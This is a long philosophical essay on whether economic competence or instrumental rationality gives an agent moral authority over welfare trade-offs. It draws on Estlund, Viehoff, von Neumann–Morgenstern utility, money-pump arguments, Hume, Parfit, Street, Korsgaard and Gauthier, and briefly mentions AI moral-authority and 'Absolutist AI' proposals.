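# Does economic competence or rationality give an agent authority over moral judgement and the weighing of people's welfare?

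## What does it mean to say that competence gives moral authority?

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people who know more, or who get more done, have a special claim to say what is right. The question belongs partly to ethics and partly to political philosophy, which studies who may decide for others and why. It also matters to welfare economics, which compares policies by how well off they leave people, because economists regularly advise governments on choices that help some people at the expense of others. One version of the question is about rationality and economic success. Does being very good at reaching goals, or at work that markets pay for, make a person, institution or machine a better judge of right and wrong, or better placed to weigh one person's losses against another's gains?

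### A budget to divide

Suppose a town council asks a retired executive to split £40 million between a commuter road and a clinic. She rescued several failing firms over thirty years, and nobody disputes her skill at it. Suppose also that spending all the money on the road would save 20,000 commuters six minutes each per working day, or 440,000 hours over a year of 220 working days, while spending it all on the clinic would prevent 15 early deaths a year. If each benefit is proportional to the money spent on it, moving money from the clinic to the road saves commuters a little over 29,000 hours for each death the clinic no longer prevents.

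People who want the executive to decide will point to her record, and they might be using it to support any of four claims.

They might mean only that she will carry out a chosen plan well. If the council has already picked the clinic, she will open it on time and within budget. Her completed projects are direct evidence for that.

They might mean that she forecasts consequences well, so that when she expects 15 deaths, or expects the new road to fill up within five years, she is usually close. Anyone can check this against her past forecasts, though skill at predicting sales may not carry over to predicting deaths.

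A stronger claim is that she judges correctly which result is better. The forecasts give a trade-off of 29,000 hours for each death, but somebody still has to decide whether that is worth accepting. Her firms had an agreed way to settle such questions, because the owners wanted profit and the accountants could measure it, but the council has no equivalent measure. A large part of the dispute is whether thirty years of picking the more profitable plan taught her anything about weighing journey time against lives.

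The boldest claim is that others must accept her decision. Once she announces the split, the councillors, commuters and patients would have a duty to go along with it, even if they think she got it wrong. It is unclear what sort of record would count as evidence for this, since the claim is about what other people owe her and only indirectly about how well she performs.

Ordinary praise ("she knows what she's doing") slides easily across all four.

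### Competence, welfare and verdicts

"Competence" covers at least two things. One is instrumental rationality, which means choosing effective means to one's ends, with consistent preferences, whatever the ends are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for him to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. Way adds that if the means to an end would be wicked or crazy, one ought not to take them. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates what would make an agent's attitudes and actions cohere from what the agent ought to do. The answers might coincide, but there are several reasons to expect them to differ. Decision theorists often describe a coherent agent with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent the agent's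 preferences. If the expected value of those numbers also ranks the agent's risky options, they are called VNM utilities, after von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Economic competence is skill at economic analysis or at tasks that produce income or output. The executive is very good at such tasks, while an economist who has never run a shop may be skilled only at analysis. Neither skill guarantees that someone is instrumentally rational in every part of life. A brilliant trader who resolves to quit smoking but keeps buying cigarettes is economically competent but irrational about smoking.

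The road and the clinic both matter because of what they do for people's welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that health is only part of welfare. Philosophers disagree about what else it includes. Some count only pleasure and the absence of pain, some count the satisfaction of desires, and some give a list of goods. So even "six minutes saved" is not yet a quantity of welfare, since one commuter may spend the time having breakfast with the children and another looking at a phone.

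To rank the possible splits, somebody has to combine the welfare of 20,000 commuters and all the clinic's patients into one overall ordering. Whoever or whatever does this is an aggregator. In the budget case it is the executive; elsewhere it might be a voting rule, a finance ministry's formula or a computer program. An aggregator usually relies on interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person gains or loses more welfare than another. The result is a moral verdict, a judgement that something is right, wrong, just or better overall. For example, "The clinic should get two thirds of the money" is a moral verdict, whereas "The clinic would prevent 15 deaths a year" is a forecast.

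Utilitarianism is one theory of how to reach such verdicts. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's equally. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, breaks the view into four parts: only the value of outcomes ultimately matters, only welfare makes outcomes valuable, a given amount of welfare has the same value whoever enjoys it, and the values of different lives can be summed. A utilitarian would convert the hours and the deaths into welfare, add them up, and choose the split with the largest total. The chapter notes that most people already accept trades of this kind when they reject extremely low speed limits, which would save some lives but inconvenience many drivers. Other people think that no number of small benefits can outweigh a death, or give extra weight to whoever is worst off. They could accept all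 the executive's forecasts and still reject the utilitarian's split.

### Advice and orders

The word "authority" is also ambiguous. A pharmacist who warns a customer that two medicines react badly has theoretical authority, which means her standing gives others reason to believe what she says. The customer would be foolish to ignore her, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* explains, a layperson is free to take an expert's advice or leave it. A baseball umpire has practical authority, which means his standing gives others a duty to do what he decides. When the umpire calls a runner out, the runner has to leave the field even if he was in fact safe. A retired player in the stands may have seen the play better, and the people near him have good reason to believe his account, but he cannot send anyone off.

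When political philosophers discuss who may rule, they usually mean practical authority. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines authority as one agent's moral power to require or forbid actions by others through commands, and distinguishes it from brute power, which an agent can have without any moral standing. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, adds that a person who refrains from murder because murder is wrong is not obeying the law's authority, and neither is a person who pays a tax only to stay out of prison. Authority exists where people have a duty to do something because the authority told them to, at least sometimes even when it told them the wrong thing.

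Expertise can seem to turn advice into orders. In an example of Viehoff's, a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation himself but can direct another passenger through it. That passenger ought to do what the doctor says, and ought to do it because the doctor says it. So here is a duty to obey that comes from superior knowledge. Viehoff points out, though, that the doctor need not be any good at moral questions. The helper already has a duty to try to save the life, and if he had no reason to save it, the doctor's instructions would not create one. Governments seldom attach that condition to their orders. They tell parents to send their children to school, full stop. The executive would stand roughly where the doctor stands if the council had already chosen the clinic and wanted it built. When she divides the money, she also has to settle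 what the town should be aiming at. (In an ordinary surgery things are different again: Estlund thinks that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent and not from the doctor's expertise.)

### The argument, step by step

Few people who take the idea seriously would say "she is good at business, therefore she should decide". A more careful version runs like this:

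1. Whether a public decision is morally right depends largely on its consequences.
2. Highly competent agents predict consequences better than other people do, and more often bring about the ones they aim at.
3. So their moral verdicts on public decisions are more reliable than other people's.
4. People should do what is right as best they can, and following a judgement more reliable than one's own is a way to do that. So others should defer to these agents' verdicts.
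5. So these agents should make the decisions.

The opening premises are persuasive because, where consequences matter a great deal, poor forecasting produces poor moral judgements. *Types of Utilitarianism* compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The first option saves 100 lives on average and the second saves 75, so a utilitarian who goes by expected results chooses the first. If a better forecaster discovers that the 10% chance is really 5%, the first option saves only 50 lives on average, and the utilitarian should choose the second. Someone with admirable values who relied on the original estimate would have chosen the wrong programme.

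Viehoff sets out what he takes to be the strongest argument that expertise can create a duty to obey. In this argument, authority is a service to those who obey. We have reason to take permissible means to meeting our moral obligations, and one such means is to follow somebody who judges the matter more reliably than we do, much as a person with a poor sense of direction follows a guide. On this view, the expert's authority makes up for a weakness in the people who follow, and they need not think that the expert deserves obedience for being clever.

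Each step still raises a question. The opening premise leaves open what besides consequences bears on a public decision. If the council had promised the clinic to a particular district, a forecast of journey times would not help anyone judge how much the promise weighs. The claim about prediction is empirical, and one thing to check is whether skill in markets carries over to hospitals. The claim is also only that competent agents bring about the consequences "they aim at", which is good for others only if the aims are good.

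The argument depends mostly on the step from better predictions to more reliable moral judgements. This step needs an unstated premise, that competent agents judge the value of the predicted results at least as well as other people do. Someone could defend this premise in several ways. Full rationality might correct an agent's values as well as its plans. The rules of rational choice, applied to a whole society, might determine how to add up welfare. Training in economics might teach people to recognise what is good for society. Or tests might show that competent people and machines judge moral questions better. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

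Deference raises two questions. Can a person sensibly accept a moral verdict on someone else's word, as she would a weather forecast? And how could people who disagree about morality identify the better judge? John Stuart Mill raised the second question in a sentence that Estlund quotes at the head of his chapter. Mill grants that the wiser or better of two people has a claim to superior weight, but says that "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is."

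The conclusion that competent agents should decide treats a reason to believe them as a right to direct others. It is also ambiguous. Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey an expert because she is an expert from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority has some other source, such as a community's need to coordinate. If the council's authority comes from its place in a legal system and voters elect a mediocre councillor over the executive, the councillor's decisions bind the town, even if the executive would have made much better ones.

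### Supporters and opponents

Plato both criticises and defends claims to authority based on competence. In a passage of the *Apology*, reproduced in Xavier University of Louisiana's *Plato's Apology 22 C*, Socrates questions the craftsmen of Athens and finds that they know many things he does not. But because each practises his craft well, each also thinks himself very wise in the most important other matters, and Socrates calls this a folly that obscures the wisdom they have. In the *Republic*, Plato argues that philosophers should govern. Viehoff calls the work perhaps the most influential statement of rule by those who know best, which Estlund named "epistocracy". The two positions are compatible because Plato's rulers qualify through knowledge of the good, which skill at a craft does not supply.

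Mill proposed extra votes for educated citizens. More recently, the philosopher Jason Brennan has argued that states should not let uninformed and irrational people vote, as Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan considers "because I know best", where it is true, a far more satisfactory justification for power than "because there are more of us". The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold expect that very intelligent machines would be better than people at finding any routes to the moral high ground, if people can tell them clearly enough what to look for. They conclude that general intelligence and moral authority may have to go together, but they are uneasy about what this would do to human autonomy.

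Some economists and philosophers deny that competence gives moral authority. Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 2020 that "Scientific authority never conveys moral authority" (quoted in Econlib's *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt*). Barnes, in *The Abuse of Expertise and the Problem with Public Economics*, objects that economists' policy advice often rests on values that do not come from economic analysis and that the public does not share. Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

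The argument's opponents disagree about where it fails. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) describes a similar argument, in which political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should therefore rule. Some defenders of democracy deny that there are true answers and treat political opinions as mere preferences. Others accept that there are true answers but say that knowledge of them is spread evenly through the population. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead disputes the claim that those who know should rule. Viehoff also grants that some people know better, but he questions whether a policy of obeying experts would help the people who adopted it.

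## What does a utility function tell us about an agent's values?

Economists say that a rational agent maximises utility, and utilitarians say that the right act does, but they mean different things by "utility". An executive can therefore be consistently rational in the economist's sense without doing what a utilitarian asks of her. The history of the word explains how the two claims came to sound alike.

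### How "utility" changed its meaning

In everyday English, utility means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who made utilitarianism widely known, used the word more narrowly. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he defined utility as an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain, for whoever's interest is in question. He took a community's interest to be "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". A town's clinic therefore had utility if it tended to make people happier, and the happiness of everyone in the town counted towards the total.

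The economist W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition of "utility" into economics in the 1870s. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, describes how economists then stopped using the word for an object's tendency to produce good and began using it for the good produced, so that "her utility" came to mean her own welfare.

Many economists later came to doubt that they could measure any such thing. According to Quiggin (2002), opponents of income redistribution attacked the use of measurable utility to judge policies, and Lionel Robbins was particularly influential in 1938 when he called all comparisons of utility between people unscientific. In 1947 Paul Samuelson showed that economists could build the standard theory of consumer demand without overtly referring to utility.

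Economic theory kept the word "utility" but now defines it only by preference. According to Broome's *Lessons from economics*, one thing has greater utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. Someone who gives her savings to strangers because she prefers to do so maximises her utility in this sense, and so does a miser who prefers to keep every penny. Economists also tend to assume that people prefer whatever is better for them, which makes it easy to slip back into the older meaning. Broome thinks that philosophers should stop using "utility" to mean a person's good.

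### Four conditions on preferences

If all we know is that someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can assign the drinks the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and 1, because the numbers show only the order of preference. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to make the numbers more informative by using choices between gambles. Their theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, concerns agents whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms.

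Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. This is a demanding requirement. The encyclopedia questions whether a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

Transitivity means that an agent who finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, also finds tea at least as good as water.

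Independence means that the part two gambles share should not affect which one an agent prefers. If she prefers tea to coffee, she should also prefer a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, as long as the remaining 70% is the same in both gambles.

Continuity means that if an agent ranks three options from best to worst, she finds some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. This means no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. The many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

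An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number, her VNM utility for it, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To calculate a gamble's expected utility, we multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results.

### Building the scale

Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere in between (the cities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). We give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. To place Bangkok, we offer her a choice between a certain holiday there and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, at varying odds. When the chance of Cardiff is 90%, she takes the lottery. At 50% she takes Bangkok. At 75% she doesn't mind which she gets, so Bangkok's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. If she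 had instead been indifferent when the chance of Cardiff was 10%, Bangkok's utility would have been 0.1, and we could infer that she found it only slightly better than Amsterdam.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use substitution to explain why numbers found in this way should predict her other choices. Suppose the same test gives Dublin a utility of 0.25, and she is offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin. She finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, and Dublin exactly as good as a 25% chance of Cardiff and a 75% chance of Amsterdam. Replacing each city with its equivalent lottery gives her a 50% chance of Cardiff (half of 75% plus half of 25%) and otherwise Amsterdam. The coin toss therefore has a utility of 0.5, the average of 0.75 and 0.25. The independence axiom is the main justification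 for the replacement, and the rest is arithmetic with probabilities.

The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. If we multiply all her utilities by 4 and add 1, Amsterdam becomes 1, Dublin 2, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. The coin toss is now worth 3, still halfway between Dublin and Bangkok, and she makes all the same choices. Her choices would stay the same with any positive multiplier and any added constant, much as a thermometer can show the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Only the relative sizes of the gaps stay fixed. On both scales, the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. We can't tell from a utility of 0.75 alone how much she would enjoy Bangkok, or whether she would enjoy it more than somebody else would.

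In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow, in a passage that Broome quotes, denied that the gaps measure how much better off she would be in one city than in another. Arrow pointed out that we could square all the numbers and describe the same person as maximising the expected value of the square root. The usual scale is more convenient, but in his view it has "nothing to do with welfare considerations". In one of Broome's examples, each hour a person spends on deep problems in philosophy does him the same amount of good. He might still prefer one hour for certain to a coin toss between two hours and none. If so, the VNM utility of one hour is more than half that of two, although one hour does him half as much good, because his utilities reflect his caution about risk as well as the benefits.

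### What a money pump proves

Philosophers often defend transitivity by showing how someone could exploit an agent who lacked it. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige is worth the slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between them is large. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

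A candidate who foresaw all this could protect himself by making the first swap and refusing the next, so a convincing version of the argument has to work against someone who knows the whole plan in advance. Suppose the dean announces that the candidate can pay $20 now to settle on A for good. If he declines, the dean will offer him B. If he declines that too, the dean will offer him C, and if he declines everything, he keeps A for free. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last step he would take C, since he prefers it to A. Knowing that, he would take B at the step before, since he prefers it to C. His choice at the start is therefore between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. If he likes A enough to pay $20 to have it instead of B, he pays, even though he could have kept A for free.

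The candidate ends up worse off by his own standards, because he prefers A to A minus $20 but his other preferences stop him from getting A. This is true whether or not it is sensible to care so much about academic titles. The same trick would fail against a consistent miser, but it could take money from someone with circular preferences among three famine charities, whom we would think muddled but kind.

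*Money-Pump Arguments* finds similar arguments compelling for completeness and independence, and finds one for continuity that almost works. However, Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, defends agents who break independence for moral reasons, as part of a proposal to train AI systems to treat some acts as forbidden. In his example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the next chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger would kill her, but not pulling it would result in many other deaths. If the chamber is empty, pulling the trigger would only frighten her. If Ronnie were sure it was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he were sure it was empty, he would have no reason to scare her. So it seems that he shouldn't pull the trigger when he is unsure either, and a principle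 equivalent to independence implies this. On Barrington's theory, though, a 1% risk of killing may be small enough to round down to zero, in which case the 1% chance of saving many lives would favour pulling the trigger. Barrington argues that such agents are not irrational and would face no pressure to become maximisers. If he is right, failing to maximise expected value can be a sign of moral commitment.

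### Three landlords

Three hypothetical landlords each inherit a house with a sitting tenant. Each can keep the tenant's low rent, raise it, or evict the tenant and sell to a developer. We assume that the landlord's welfare (L) and the tenant's welfare (T) can be measured on a single scale, and that nobody else is affected. One landlord is a benefactor, whose utility is L + T, another is an egoist, whose utility is L, and the third is a sadist, whose utility is −T. The last three columns of the table show each landlord's utility, rescaled so that the best outcome for that landlord is 1 and the worst is 0.

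| Outcome | L | T | Benefactor | Egoist | Sadist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the low rent | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the rent | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Evict | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If each landlord ranks gambles by the expected value of these numbers, all three satisfy all four axioms, and no dean could pump money out of any of them. They may also be hard to tell apart. Suppose each is in a legal dispute that is equally likely to end in a permanently low rent or an eviction, and can settle it by agreeing on the higher rent. The benefactor values the dispute at 0.5 and the settlement at 0.75, the egoist values them at 0.25 and 1, and the sadist at 0.5 and 0.6. All three therefore settle, and a solicitor who handled only these cases might think them equally sensible.

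The tenants would see a large difference between the landlords. The benefactor gives their welfare positive weight, the egoist gives it none, and the sadist gives it negative weight. A better solicitor would help each landlord get what he or she wants, which would benefit the benefactor's tenant and badly harm the sadist's. Philosophers who think reason itself condemns the sadist have to appeal to something beyond these four conditions.

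The benefactor chooses as a utilitarian would in this case because her utility function happens to equal the total welfare of everyone involved. A landlord who gave the tenant's welfare a tenth of the weight of her own would maximise her utility just as consistently, but she would rank eviction (utility 4) above keeping the low rent (utility 3).

For this reason Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, seems to me too quick to infer a moral theory from a method of choosing.

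Roff argues that a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it produces, because both pick whatever maximises a value. But a chess program rewarded for winning gives no weight to its opponent's pleasure or pain, so it lacks the utilitarian's concern for everyone's welfare. Roff recognises that the design of the reward determines which values the program serves.

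Utility functions don't have to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the common misconception that they do to the selfish preferences in many economic models. An agent's utility function can reflect concern for others. It can also reflect a dislike of lying, if the description of each outcome includes whether the agent lied to bring it about.

### Is everyone a maximiser?

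This freedom to describe outcomes creates a difficulty. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that lead many people to violate independence. In the encyclopedia's version, one of 100 tickets is drawn. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing in each case. Here many take the chance of $2,500. The two choices differ only in the payoff from the same 66 tickets, which is $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same amount under either option, so by independence they should not affect which option a person prefers.

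One defence of these people is that winning nothing feels worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain. If we list "nothing, with regret" and "nothing" as separate outcomes, the violation disappears. That may well be a fair account of what people care about, but we could explain away any violation this way. The candidate in the dean's office could insist that "A, when I might have had C" is a different outcome from plain A, and his preferences would no longer be circular. At the extreme, we could assign 1 to the complete history in which an agent does exactly what he did, and 0 to every other history. Any behaviour maximises a function of this kind, including that of a drunk who walks into every lamp post on his way home.

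One of the two responses the encyclopedia describes is to accept the result and treat expected utility theory as a way of organising what we know about an agent's desires and beliefs. On this view nobody can fail to be a maximiser, so calling someone a maximiser does not imply that she has good judgement.

Other theorists restrict which differences make two outcomes distinct. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. With this restriction, the theory is again a standard that people can fail to meet. However, applying it requires knowing which differences it is rational to care about, and the four axioms don't specify that. Even if we knew, the sadist would still meet the standard, since the difference between a housed tenant and a homeless one is plainly real.

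The executive's business record isn't trivial in this way, since she could have failed to make the profits her firms' owners wanted. But the council has given her no target to meet on the road and the clinic.

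## Can a fully rational agent have the wrong values?

David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that people's ends never come from reason. If he was right, the sadistic landlord could reason perfectly and still want his tenant to be homeless. Many philosophers have since tried to prove him wrong, and if one of them succeeded, skill at reasoning might be a sign of good values.

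### Hume on ends

Hume recognised two kinds of reasoning. We work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and we learn from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he can pay for, and he wouldn't bother if he cared nothing about his debts or his shopping. In the same way, people don't try to find out what causes what if they care about neither the cause nor the effect. Hume called reason the "slave of the passions" because he concluded that it can direct a desire we already have but can't produce one. It can't hold a desire back either, because that would take an opposing impulse, which reason can't produce.

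Hume added that a desire can't be true or false. A belief can misrepresent the world, but he thought that being angry no more represents anything than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. We call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit he wrongly thinks delicious, or when someone chooses means that won't work. In both cases the mistake is in the belief. Where there is no such mistake, Hume held, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to accept total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. People often quote only the first example, but the second shows that he wasn't defending selfishness.

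Hume also thought good values can look like a product of reasoning because desires such as benevolence and kindness to children are often calm, and disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. If he is right, a level-headed executive who cares about the town may seem to have reasoned her way to that concern even though reasoning didn't produce it.

Reason may have a larger role than Hume allowed without determining our ends. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who intends to respect another person's privacy and so decides to knock before entering their room. Knocking is what respecting the person's privacy amounts to on that occasion, rather than a means of producing a state of affairs in which their privacy is respected, and working that out can take thought. But the reasoning still begins with the intention to respect privacy.

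Hume's present-day followers also leave some room for criticising ends. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines Amelia, who badly wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. Suppose she could have one only by giving up everything else she wants, and she will keep wasting effort on it as long as she cares about it. Then she has reason to try to stop caring, because the rest of her life would go better. Hubin thinks a Humean can say all this, but a Humean can't say that her wish is irrational in itself.

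### Agony on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that some desires are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with a person's other desires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesdays are only a convention of the calendar. Parfit called him irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain. Parfit later argued that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whatever else they want. On this view, the man has a reason to want to avoid agony on Tuesday and fails to respond to it.

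The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in 2009. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, reports her argument that there are two ways to fill in his story. In one, he is indifferent only while Tuesday is in the future, and his ordinary concern returns at midnight, when Tuesday begins. His earlier and later selves then have conflicting preferences, so a clinic that charged £20 to move an appointment could profit from him. On Monday he would pay to swap a mild pain on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday, and early on Tuesday he would pay to swap back. Humeans, too, can criticise this familiar sort of inconsistency.

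In the other version he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday, even while in pain. Street suggests that he is then less obviously irrational. He feels the pain but doesn't mind it, perhaps like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the heat of burning coals. So he may not be suffering in the ordinary way.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that this changes the subject. If his Tuesday pains don't make him suffer, he may be sensibly choosing to have pains on the days when they bother him least. To remove this complication, the post describes a machine that can produce any experience. He can choose either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to Tuesdays, and if he chooses the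 intense suffering, he no longer looks reasonable.

The machine example shows that Street made the man seem sane partly by making his Tuesdays less awful, but it is less clear that it identifies a mistake in his reasoning. A man who chose the intense suffering would know exactly what to expect and would never wish he had chosen otherwise, except while the machine was deceiving him. The post relies on the intuition that he is irrational, but a Humean can feel that something is very wrong with him without agreeing that he has reasoned badly.

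### Caligula and Annabel

The man with the odd view of Tuesdays harms only himself. In 1999 Allan Gibbard gave the example of an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose overriding aim is to make others suffer. This Caligula has accurate beliefs, plans well and never wavers.

Parfit would say that the suffering of Caligula's victims gives him a reason to stop, and that he fails to respond to it. Street thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, given the facts. On her view, Caligula has reason to torture people and makes no mistake by his own standards. Many philosophers regard this as a refutation of her view. Street accepts the implication, and points out that a perfectly coherent Caligula would be very unlike any actual human being. Her view also doesn't require us to tolerate him, since our own values give us every reason to stop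 him. Hubin similarly says he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons that their values give them.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. Raz finds it hard to deny that she has reason to feed the child, and therefore to buy food, even though feeding him isn't one of her ends. He also thinks that a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by making it his goal to kill him. For Raz, reasons to take the means come from the value of what they lead to, whether or not anyone is aiming at it. On Hubin's view, buying food would be rationally advisable for Annabel only if it served something she valued, such as staying out of court. We could still say that she ought to buy it, but we would be judging by our values rather than hers.

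If we follow Raz and Parfit and call people fully rational only when they respond to all the reasons they have, including moral ones, then a fully rational agent can't have the wrong values. But consistent choices and a long record of achieving goals would no longer be enough to show that someone is fully rational, because Caligula could have both. Anyone who wanted to call the executive rational in this sense would first have to check her values.

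### Korsgaard and the value of humanity

Other philosophers have tried to show that Caligula is less coherent than he looks. Christine Korsgaard's best-known attempt, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. A nurse who feels like going home early can ask whether the feeling is a reason to go. Korsgaard thinks the nurse needs a description of herself under which she values her life and her actions to answer this, perhaps as a nurse or as somebody's mother.

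The nurse could give up any particular role, but she would still need some conception of herself to act on, because she is the kind of creature that acts for reasons. So if she treats any of her roles as a source of reasons, she must also value being that kind of creature, which Korsgaard calls valuing one's own humanity. Other people have humanity too, and Korsgaard argues that reasons are by nature public, so the nurse has to value theirs as well. By the same argument, if Caligula takes himself to have reasons, he has to value the people he tortures.

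Critics mostly reject the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. Caligula can admit that he values his own power of choice and that his victims have the same power. Consistency then requires him to admit that each victim has an equally good reason to value their own. It doesn't obviously require him to value theirs, just as a father can consistently treasure his own daughter and not other people's.

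Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. When someone shouts "stop, you're hurting me", we can't help hearing that person give us a reason. But it seems we can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player may see why her opponent wants to move his bishop, and use that understanding to trap it.

David Enoch attacked an earlier step in the argument. Even if nobody can act for reasons without taking on moral commitments, someone might still ask why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does something very similar without the commitments. Korsgaard's defenders answer that we have no choice about being agents. Enoch doubts that this helps, since being unable to quit a game doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to play it well.

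### Gauthier and the prisoner's dilemma

Sylvan lists David Gauthier among the philosophers who thought that practical rationality is entirely instrumental. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that people who care only about their own ends still do better if they are disposed to keep fair agreements.

Suppose two farmers agree to mend a shared drain, each working on his own end, out of the other's sight. Each can cooperate by doing the work or defect by staying at home. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the farmer choosing the row, and the second is his neighbour's.

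| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Farmer defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the neighbour cooperates, the farmer gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the neighbour defects, the farmer gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So he does better by defecting whatever his neighbour does. If the neighbour reasons the same way, they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

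Gauthier calls someone who always reasons like this a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If everyone can tell which type the others are, two constrained maximisers get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser finds no one to exploit and always gets 1. An agent who could choose her own character would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser, purely for her own benefit.

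Real people are harder to read. Suppose that half the farmers in the valley are constrained maximisers, and that two of them recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time, and both defect when he fails. A constrained maximiser then averages 2.6 with her own kind (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) and 0.8 with the others (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1), or 1.7 overall. A straightforward maximiser averages 1.6 with constrained maximisers (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) and 1 with his own kind, or 1.3 overall. If he fools constrained maximisers half the time instead, his average rises to 1.75 and the constrained maximiser's falls to 1.55. Gauthier's conclusion therefore depends on how often straightforward maximisers can fool constrained ones.

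Gauthier's argument also depends on a step from the rationality of a disposition to the rationality of acting on it. Once the farmer knows his neighbour has finished work, he would gain by going home. Gauthier says it is rational for him to keep his word, because doing so expresses a disposition that it was rational to have. Parfit disagrees. He imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats have no effect on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

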